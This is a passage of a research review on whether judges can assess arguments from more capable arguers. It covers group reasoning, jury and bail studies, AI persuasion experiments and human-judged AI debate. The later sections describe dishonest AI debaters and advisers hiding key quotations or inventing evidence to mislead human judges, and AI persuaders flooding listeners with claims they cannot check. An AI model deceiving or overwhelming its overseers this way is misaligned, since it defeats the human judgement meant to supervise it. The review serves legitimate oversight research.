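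Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analysed the intelligence scores of 929 people using methods that avoid these problems, and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than higher scorers did. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Tom Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic, and did find that low scorers were worse at telling which of their own answers were right.

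The criticism of the graph doesn't explain why low scorers marked other people's tests less accurately, the result that matters most for judges. But that result comes from only 36 students, and they saw better answers without hearing any reasons for them. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, a short lesson in logic made low scorers more realistic about their own performance, so an explanation may help even when seeing the right answer doesn't.

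### One person convinces a group

The selection task is a standard puzzle for studying whether explanations work. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

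David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to students alone and in groups of five or six. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 10% to 20% of people usually solve it alone, but 70% to 80% did so after discussing it. In this pattern, which psychologists call "truth wins", a group adopts the answer of a member who understands the problem, even if nobody else held it at first.

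That rule may not explain the whole improvement. If each person had a 10% chance of success, a group of five would include at least one solver 41% of the time, and with a 20% chance and six members, the figure would be 74%. So some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably reached the answer by combining partial insights in discussion. Most people don't expect groups to do this well. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that even specialists underestimated how much discussion helps with this task.

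A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds the most confident. To rule this out, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student must find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. After answering each puzzle, the student read a short argument by an earlier participant. It was printed, so the student heard no tone of voice, and it contained no phrases such as "it's obvious".

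Students who had the wrong answer switched 45% of the time after reading an argument for the right one. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one. The arguments came from other participants, so their success was not due to an expert's skill in explaining.

Trouche and colleagues also tested 215 people online with a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Many people say that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The participants who were surest of their original answer were as likely to change it as the least sure.

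In two further experiments, with adults and with ten-year-olds, people solved problems alone, then in groups, and then alone again. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind, which they could not have done if they had only deferred to the best member.

These experiments show that people who miss a puzzle can often follow someone who has solved it. But the solver was more able only at that puzzle. Trouche and colleagues did not compare people with large and small gaps in general reasoning ability, so their results don't show how large a gap an argument can overcome. In 55% of cases, one correct argument on paper did not convince a student who had the wrong answer. In a discussion, the person who is right can find out what the other has misunderstood and try again.

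Right answers can also spread through larger groups. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), found that a counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it. When they could only show one another their answers, it spread little or not at all. This is to be expected if most people start out wrong. Suppose that 15% of people have the right answer and someone looks at the answers of four neighbours. There is a 48% chance that at least one neighbour is right, but only about a 1% chance that most of them are. Following the majority would therefore rarely lead that person to the right answer, but a single neighbour with a good argument might.

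### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) described the conditions under which a group can be expected to follow a member who has the right answer. The members must accept the same rules for settling the question and have enough information to apply them. The member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer, and the members who are wrong must reason well enough to recognise that it is correct.

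The puzzles meet these conditions for most people because a demonstration takes only a line or two. The dispute about the two hospitals' death rates may not meet them, because the two sides have not agreed on a rule for deciding which comparison counts.

When no one demonstrates the right answer, people rely more on confidence. For questions about general knowledge or what people have just seen, researchers can reproduce a group's decision fairly well by weighting each member's answer by that member's confidence. Relying on confidence works to the extent that confident people are more often right.

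Confidence sometimes matters even when the right answer can be demonstrated. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson (2013) found that people who are alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, often don't mention it, which is one reason a correct member may have no influence.

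Trouche and colleagues have a partial reply. Some people pick the right answer to a multiple-choice problem by luck. They will probably be unsure of it and unable to defend it, so the group's failure to follow them doesn't show that groups favor confidence over good arguments. In their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues used open questions or checked that people with the right answer had also given a good reason for it.

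The motives of the people arguing also matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when group members disagree about the answer but share an incentive to get it right. In a formal debate, one arguer may want the judge to be wrong. The bad arguments in the Paris experiment were honest mistakes, such as the claim that the ball must cost 10 cents because the bat costs $1. Nobody who had worked out the right answer accepted them, but someone who understood the problem and wanted to mislead could have written more convincing ones.

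### The claim about thirty IQ points

The popular claim that people more than 30 IQ points apart cannot communicate goes back to Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied highly intelligent children in New York in the 1920s and 1930s. In *Children Above 180 IQ*, published after her death in 1942, she wrote that children follow a leader who is more intelligent than they are, but not too much more. She observed that when the difference exceeded about 30 points, a pattern of leadership generally failed to form or broke up.

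Hollingworth observed which children led which others. She did not measure whether they understood one another, and children can have many reasons not to follow a much brighter classmate, such as different interests. The popular version turns her observation into a limit on what adults can understand. If it were true, an adult with an IQ of 130 could not talk to half the population.

A 30-point difference in IQ also meant something different at the time. Psychologists calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100. A 30-point difference was therefore 1.8 years of mental age between two six-year-olds and 3.6 years between two twelve-year-olds. On modern tests, 30 points is two standard deviations, which indicates how rare a score is rather than how much more someone understands.

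### Simonton's model of influence

In 1985, Dean Keith Simonton developed a more precise version of the idea, modelling how a person's influence in a group depends on how far their intelligence exceeds the group's average. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) describes four versions of his model, each adding an assumption.

In the simplest version, people follow anyone who is better than they are at solving problems. With a standard deviation of 16 points, a person with an IQ of 100 exceeds half the population, one with 116 exceeds 84%, and one with 132 exceeds 98%. Influence always rises with intelligence, but each further 16 points adds less.

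The second version adds comprehension. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation above them, because more intelligent people propose more complicated solutions and use more complicated language. The third version adds criticism from people who are more intelligent than the speaker. The speaker's influence is then the share of the group who are less intelligent but can still follow, minus the share who are more intelligent:

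| Speaker's IQ | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The peak is at an IQ of 119, about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. In the fourth version, the same advantage applies to any group, so the best IQ for leading a group with an average of 110 is about 129. Simonton expected the best advantage to be larger in groups that care mainly about getting a task done and smaller in groups that care mainly about relationships.

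The location of the peak is a poor guide to how far above their own ability people can follow a speaker. If they can follow someone up to k standard deviations above them, the difference in the last column is largest when the speaker is k/2 + (ln 2)/k standard deviations above the average. This is 1.19 for k = 1 and 1.35 for k = 2, so doubling the limit moves the peak by only two or three IQ points. An experiment that finds a peak near 1.2 therefore can't show whether people stop understanding speakers 15 points above them or 30.

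The model also assumes that intelligent people don't simplify what they say, since simplifying might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if speakers could simplify without seeming either, comprehension would no longer matter and the first version of the model would apply. A debater who needs a particular judge's verdict has a strong reason to simplify for that judge. This works better for some subjects than others, because shortening some arguments removes a step they need to be sound.

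### Testing the model on managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the fourth version on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. They collected data on 379 managers in 30 countries over six years. Of these, 171 had complete data, including a score on a 12-minute intelligence test. Subordinates, colleagues and superiors, about eight per manager, rated how often the manager behaved like an effective leader, for instance by setting out a strategy or inspiring people. The analysis adjusted for the managers' personality, age and gender, and for differences between companies, countries and years.

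The researchers assumed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. They peaked at about 120, which is compatible with the prediction. Ratings rose with intelligence among managers with scores around 106 and fell among those around 128. The pattern held for eight of ten kinds of effective leadership, but ineffective leadership showed no corresponding pattern.

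The evidence for the decline at the top is weak. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about 10 of the 171 had an IQ above 130. Relating IQ to ratings with a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, about 3% more of the differences in ratings. Nobody tested the subordinates' IQ, so the gap between each manager and their subordinates is unknown.

More importantly for judging, the ratings do not measure comprehension. A subordinate can understand a very intelligent manager and still find them cold. The University of Lausanne notes that the study relied mainly on perceptions of the managers' effectiveness rather than objective performance. It quotes Antonakis as expecting very intelligent leaders to have fewer problems in strategic roles, where people judge them mostly by results.

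Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's research on American presidents, which found that more intellectually brilliant presidents performed better overall, but that the brightest won by the narrowest margins. A judge who chose between arguers the way voters chose between those candidates would sometimes reject the better arguer because they were harder to follow.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

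Simonton's model implies that a speaker far above the audience would have almost no influence. Experiments with AI systems don't support this, though the systems were not necessarily better reasoners than the people they competed with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again.

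The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Some returned after further coaching, where they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows the shift in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

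| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment, canvassers who had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by about 6 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 17 pence.

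Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI systems write at the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and listeners rated the arguments as weaker. A listener who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including time to read and reply, so few listeners could have checked many of them.

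This is a different kind of success from that of the student who explains the price of the ball, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers. The experiments therefore can't show whether the listeners' opinions became more accurate. Some AI systems made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. No one argued for the other side, so the set-up resembles consultancy more than debate, where an equally fast opponent could challenge the claims. The effects on opinion faded substantially within months for both human and AI persuaders.

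Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listeners changed the AI systems' lead over human persuaders, and found a significant effect for only two. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, perhaps because their views could shift further, and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 for those who knew more). The main text describes the characteristics only broadly, as demographic, political and psychological, and gives no result for education or reasoning ability.

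If a study found that an AI system's lead over a human persuader did not depend on listeners' ability, able listeners could still be harder to persuade. For example, able listeners might move 6 points towards the human and 11 towards the AI system, while less able listeners move 10 and 15. The lead is 5 points in both groups, but the able listeners move 4 points less towards each persuader.

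## Evidence from courts and juries

Unlike the AI persuaders in those experiments, each side in a trial faces a trained opponent, who can call experts and cross-examine the other side's. The jurors who decide are members of the public with very different levels of education, and lawyers have long worried about whether they can judge the competing arguments. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between two experts when the court needs experts because jurors lack their knowledge.

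Trials are hard to use as evidence about judging accuracy because researchers seldom know the right verdict. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) gives the example of lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. Experts disagreed about whether it had caused the plaintiffs' cancer, and some juries found for the plaintiffs while others found for the manufacturer. One of the trial judges wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides. Most researchers therefore measure something other than accuracy, such as whether the jury agreed with the trial judge or how well jurors understood the testimony.

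### Agreement between juries and trial judges

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges about 3,576 criminal trials held in the 1950s. The judges reported the jury's verdict and the one they would have reached themselves. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table counts half of the hung juries as convicting and half as acquitting.

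| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

The juries and trial judges in the newer study agreed 75% of the time, but chance could account for much of this because both usually favoured conviction. If they had convicted people at random, at the same rates, they would still have agreed 61% of the time.

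The rate at which juries and trial judges agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If each case has one right verdict, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so with 75% agreement their average accuracy can't be above 87.5%, though it could be much lower.

In most disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the trial judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because juries need stronger evidence to convict. They had trial judges and jurors rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. When trial judges rated it 4, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. At 5, the figures were over 90% for trial judges and nearly 80% for juries. In terms of signal detection theory, the juries had a stricter cutoff. They may have understood the evidence as well as the trial judges did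 but disagreed with them about how much doubt is reasonable.

Strictness can't explain every disagreement, because it would make them all go the same way, and in 6% of the newer cases the jury convicted someone the trial judge would have acquitted. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of disagreements to the facts alone, 21% to values alone, and 45% to both. Critics objected that Kalven and Zeisel relied too heavily on trial judges' opinions of what jurors were thinking. Jurors can also disagree with a trial judge about the facts without misunderstanding anything, for instance because they don't believe a witness.

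### Disagreement in difficult cases

If trial judges can follow difficult evidence and jurors can't, the two groups should disagree more often when the evidence is difficult. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this by asking both judges and jurors how complex the evidence was. The table shows how often the jury and trial judge agreed on the verdict.

| Complexity of the evidence | As rated by the trial judge | As rated by the jury |
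|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) |
| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Agreement between judges and juries did not fall steadily as the evidence became more complex. It also changed little with the complexity of the law, from 78% in the simplest cases to 72% in the most complex. Hans reports that Kalven and Zeisel, and later Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod, also found no more disagreement in difficult cases. She concludes that jurors' failure to understand evidence is not the main cause of disagreement.

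That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary trials, but there is little data on hard ones. Trial judges rated the evidence as highly complex in only 13 cases. They agreed with the juries in 54% of those cases, which is close to the 50% we would expect if the juries had tossed a coin, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%.

The test also assumes that trial judges understand difficult evidence better than jurors do. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of American federal judges had majored in science or technology. If trial judges and juries both side with the more impressive expert, they will agree even when neither understands the testimony.

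Eisenberg and colleagues also recorded jurors' education on a scale from 1 (did not finish high school) to 5 (postgraduate work). The average was about 3.5 both for juries that agreed with the trial judge and for juries that disagreed. This is only a weak test of whether education matters, because averaging across the eight or twelve members of a jury hides most of the differences between them. Agreement between judge and jury varied much more by location, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, though different kinds of cases may have reached trial in each place.

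Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely. According to Hans, he considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one trial where he found problems, several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease. Their expert said that the disease gets progressively worse, so the jury awarded damages as if everyone would become as ill as the sickest plaintiff. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called nobody to explain this. More capable jurors might have made the same mistake, because neither side presented this fact.

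### Complicated testimony

Mock trials let researchers make testimony harder to understand without changing its content. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults a one-hour video of a lawsuit by a man who blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. In one version, his expert explained in plain language that PCBs had caused liver disease and other illnesses in animals. In another, the expert reported the same findings using terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". The researchers also gave him either an outstanding academic record or a more modest one. The defence's expert always used jargon and had an outstanding record.

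| Plaintiff's expert | Mock jurors | Found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made the plaintiff's expert more convincing when he used jargon, but made no significant difference when he spoke plainly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors who can't evaluate what an expert says rely on who the expert is. Goldman also counts credentials as evidence that a novice can use. But even with strong credentials, the plaintiff's expert was only as well qualified as the defence's, so credentials gave these jurors no good reason to pick a side, yet nearly all of them believed him.

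The expert with strong credentials was also more convincing when he was harder to understand, though Simonton's model of influence would predict the opposite. An expert who knew this could use jargon to make a weak argument more persuasive and harder to check.

The study is small, and some of its results are weaker than they appear. Cooper and colleagues report a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 91% and 64%. But those percentages represent about 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16, and the same test on those counts gives about 0.18. The difference in the probability estimates is better evidence. The mock jurors saw no cross-examination and didn't discuss the case. Nobody tested their reasoning ability, so the experiment can't show whether better reasoners relied less on credentials.

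Jurors in real trials seem to pay more attention to content. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions for witnesses. Hans reports that only 5.8% of the jurors' 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. However, experts usually describe their credentials in court, so jurors had little need to ask about them. The questions also don't show what decided the jurors' votes.

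### Education, deliberation and DNA evidence

In *Science in the jury box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues examined more directly how jurors' education related to their understanding of evidence. They showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock robbery trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well overall, and those with more education understood it better. Education is an imperfect measure of reasoning ability, since people with more schooling may also know more about genetics or be more used to taking tests.

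The jurors took a comprehension test before and after deliberating in groups. Those with less formal education understood less at first and improved the most. They also had more room to improve, but the result fits the experiments in which one person who understood a puzzle convinced the rest of the group. In recordings of the Arizona juries, Diamond also saw that the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

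To understand DNA evidence, jurors must combine it with everything else they know about the case. The prosecution in the mock trial said the DNA test would exclude 99.98% of people, so about 1 person in 5,000 would match by chance. In a city with 500,000 possible suspects, about 100 people would match. One common mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to conclude that the defendant is 99.98% likely to be guilty. The opposite mistake is to ignore the match because so many other people would match too.

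Suppose that before hearing about the DNA, a juror thinks there is a 10% chance the hairs came from the defendant. If the laboratory made no mistakes, the match should raise this to about 99.8%. But if the police found the defendant only by testing people at random, and everyone in the city was equally likely to have left the hairs, the match should leave the juror only about 1% confident. An earlier paper on the same experiment, also called *Science in the Jury Box*, found that jurors' mistakes favoured the defence more often than the prosecution.

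Some people have trouble with much simpler statistics. Hans describes an experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues on the risk that a psychiatric patient would become violent. People who were worse with numbers were less likely to recognise that "10 out of 100" and "10%" were the same risk.

Jurors in the mitochondrial DNA experiment also understood the evidence less well if they had more reservations about science or worried that the hair samples were contaminated. According to *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006), jurors who could take notes and also had a notebook with the experts' slides, a checklist and a glossary understood the evidence better after deliberation than those who could only take notes.

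### Whether an opposing expert helps

In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert makes jurors better at telling sound testimony from unsound testimony, or just more suspicious of experts. They gave mock jurors a case summary in which an expert relied on either good or poor research, and some of the jurors also heard from an opposing expert. Hans reports that the jurors noticed the difference in quality, but the opposing expert didn't make them more sensitive to it. Jurors who heard the opposing expert were more sceptical of the first expert even when the research was good.

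Suppose that jurors accept 70% of sound expert testimony and 50% of unsound testimony, and that an opposing expert lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. If half of all testimony is sound, the jurors will judge 60% of it correctly whether or not they hear the opposing expert. Hearing the opposing expert makes them reject more of the unsound testimony, but also more of the sound testimony.

Later studies have found that opposing experts can reduce the influence of forensic evidence. In a 2021 experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor for a definite judgement, or that it excluded the defendant. Criticising the method and citing its error rate was less effective. But in a 2024 study by Garrett and colleagues, a defence expert who discussed research on the limits of firearms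 examination did reduce the influence of the prosecution's examiner.

Reducing the influence of evidence is useful only if jurors would otherwise have trusted it too much, so these results don't show that opposing experts make verdicts more accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* says that opposing testimony and cross-examination only sometimes help jurors see flaws in expert evidence, and that trial judges and lawyers are also poor at evaluating it. In a criminal trial, general suspicion of experts tends to help the defendant, because the prosecution has to prove its case.

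### Professional judges with different policies

Even trained legal professionals can disagree a lot about the kind of case they handle every day. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing with lawyers on both sides, the magistrate either released the defendant on a promise to return to court or required a cash payment for release.

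The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and previous warrants. They first set aside the roughly 18% of cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could explain. They read the records of 100 of these cases and found errors on forms, charges from other counties and details missing from the court data. In the remaining cases, a simple tree matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

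But a tree that predicted one magistrate's decisions well often predicted other magistrates' decisions poorly. One magistrate's trees had an error rate of around 6% on that magistrate's own cases and a much higher rate on two colleagues' cases. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time.

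A difference in policy could produce this pattern without any difference in ability. Suppose one magistrate releases everyone who has no previous warrants, and another releases everyone over 30. Both follow their rules perfectly, but they will disagree about every 22-year-old with no warrants. If the magistrates had disagreed because they made many careless mistakes, trees based on their own decisions would have predicted those decisions poorly too.

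Manchanda and colleagues didn't measure the magistrates' ability, so they can't rule out that it also played a part. Someone who reasons badly about risk could still apply a bad rule consistently. The tree analysis also set aside the cases that no tree could explain, which made the magistrates look more consistent. No two magistrates decided the same case, so some differences in outcome may reflect real differences between defendants. For the same reason, the finding that two of the magistrates disagree about 94% of defendants aged 24 or under comes from comparing the models' predictions, not the magistrates' decisions.

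Data on whether released defendants returned to court or committed new crimes could help show which magistrates predict risk well. But two magistrates who agreed that a defendant had a 10% chance of missing court could still disagree about whether that was low enough for release.

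## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Researchers who test debate as a way to supervise AI know the right answers, so they can measure judges' accuracy directly, which isn't possible when two magistrates disagree about a defendant. How much we can learn about reasoning ability from their results depends on who the judges are and how they differ from the debaters.

### Debates about a hidden story

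The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In its hard section, most people who had only 45 seconds with the text answered incorrectly, while everyone with unlimited time answered correctly. The answers are therefore hard to guess but clear to a careful reader.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first experiments, with people as debaters. Each side spoke once in the first experiment and twice in the second. According to Carro and colleagues, neither kind of debate made judges more accurate. One possible reason is that the debates were too short. When each side speaks only once, nobody answers an objection. Even with a second round, a dishonest debater can use it to attack a sound argument, and the judge never hears the reply.

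Michael and colleagues reported a positive result in 2023. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges: 12 students from New York University's debate team, 6 members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from a science-fiction story. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could leave out passages but not pass off invented ones as real. In each round, the two debaters together could show the judge about 1.8% of the story.

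The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Since the judges and debaters came from the same group, the gap between them was in the information they had, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who reason less well than the debaters.

An opponent in a debate helps the judge by quoting evidence that the other side leaves out. In an invented example, the question is whether a captain deliberately stranded his crew. An adviser who has to argue that he did quotes a line in which the captain pulls a fuse from the engine and pockets it, but leaves out a line two pages later that shows the fuse was faulty and he was about to replace it. Without an opponent to quote the later line, the judge must think to ask why the captain pulled the fuse, and then notice if the adviser dodges the question.

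Michael and colleagues' analysis of the mistakes fits this explanation. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancy, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of those in debate. Better reasoning by the judge would not have helped much in those debates, because a judge can't weigh a passage that neither debater quotes.

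Even if waiting had corrected the third of mistaken verdicts that judges gave too early, accuracy would have risen only from 84% to about 89%. The penalty for waiting was small. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each further round, so another round lowered the score about as much as giving the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 83%. Judges who stopped early may have been able to evaluate a reply well but underestimated how much they would learn from hearing one.

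The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy procedure only in June, by which time many participants had practised judging and received feedback. If anything, this should have helped them in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, they found no difference between the two procedures. They suggest this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or because their instructions to it were not the best.

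### Screened judges and persuasive AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They also used verified quotations and science-fiction stories hidden from the judges. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second AI system picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Both sides used this method, so the honest side had no advantage in skill.

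The researchers recruited 30 people through a platform for paid annotators, trained them, and kept 21 after a test. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and gave good explanations, rather than those who were right most often, because debate is meant for questions where nobody can check whether a judge is right.

People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who read a finished debate. This is a little surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The result suggests that skill at asking questions mattered little when an opponent was already looking for flaws.

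Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every mistaken verdict. In debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because that debater chose quotations poorly. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

Judges should therefore differ more in consultancy than in debate. A poor choice of quotations handicaps everyone who judges that debate, but some people are better than others at questioning a dishonest adviser. Suppose half the advisers are honest, and all judges are right 95% of the time when the adviser is honest. If one judge sees through 80% of the dishonest advisers and another sees through 40%, their overall accuracy will be about 88% and 68%. In a debate, the opponent shows both judges the missing quotation. If the first judge is then right 92% of the time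 and the second 84%, the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.

Judges' calibration should also differ more in consultancy than in debate. A judge who doesn't notice an omission will often be confident in the wrong answer, while one who suspects it can report some doubt.

Even so, comparing individual judges' scores could exaggerate this effect. Each judge received 47 questions in the final phase. If Khan and colleagues had divided these equally among four procedures, a judge would have given only about 12 verdicts in each. Chance alone would typically move a judge's score by about 9 percentage points in a procedure with 88% accuracy and about 12 in one with 78%. Consultancy scores would therefore vary more even if all the judges were equally able.

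Screening reduces the differences too. If the researchers had removed exactly the weakest 9 of 30 people, the remaining judges would have been about half a standard deviation better than the original group, and their abilities would have varied about 30% less. The real screening was less precise because it selected for agreement and good explanations, which are only partly related to ability. Khan and colleagues' conclusion that debate is robust to variation in judges' skill is based mainly on their comparisons of AI judges. Their human judges were too carefully chosen to show what would happen with people who argue or read less well.

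Judges were more often right when they were more confident. In debates that they only read, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the remaining verdicts must have been right. The judges were somewhat underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had been overconfident when they felt most certain.

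The verified quotations probably explain much of the success of both studies. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to discover this. They also acknowledge that their debaters had more information than the judges, whereas future AI systems may also reason better than their judges.

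### Judges who start with a mistaken belief

People often have opinions about a subject before they judge arguments about it, but not about a story they have never read. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge debates about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped them by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. Belief is a poor measure of reasoning ability, though, because people can reason well from bad information or hold correct beliefs they can't defend.

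Carro and colleagues sorted people in a similar way, but chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. They expected people to have weaker opinions about these and so be more willing to change them. They recruited online judges who spoke English as a first language and had a good record on the platform. After exclusions, they had 507 responses across five experiments. Each person judged one debate or consultancy.

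In one debate, the two sides disagreed about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One said the government banned such flights, restricting an existing market. The other said the government paid for exploratory research and later decided that supersonic travel wasn't viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this immediately, but one who has never heard of it has to choose between two confident accounts.

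Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before reading the debate, people said which of two general beliefs they held, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between the two specific claims, read the debate and chose again. Where too many people in a group held the same general belief, the researchers randomly removed some, so about half of the 92 debate judges started with a false general belief.

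The 92 judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages correspond to 38 and 53 people. The 80 judges in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, or from 41 people to 39. The number of people who changed their minds is more informative than the totals:

| Procedure | Right before | Switched to wrong | Switched to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 38 | 4 | 19 | 53 |
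| Consultancy (80 judges) | 41 | 18 | 16 | 39 |

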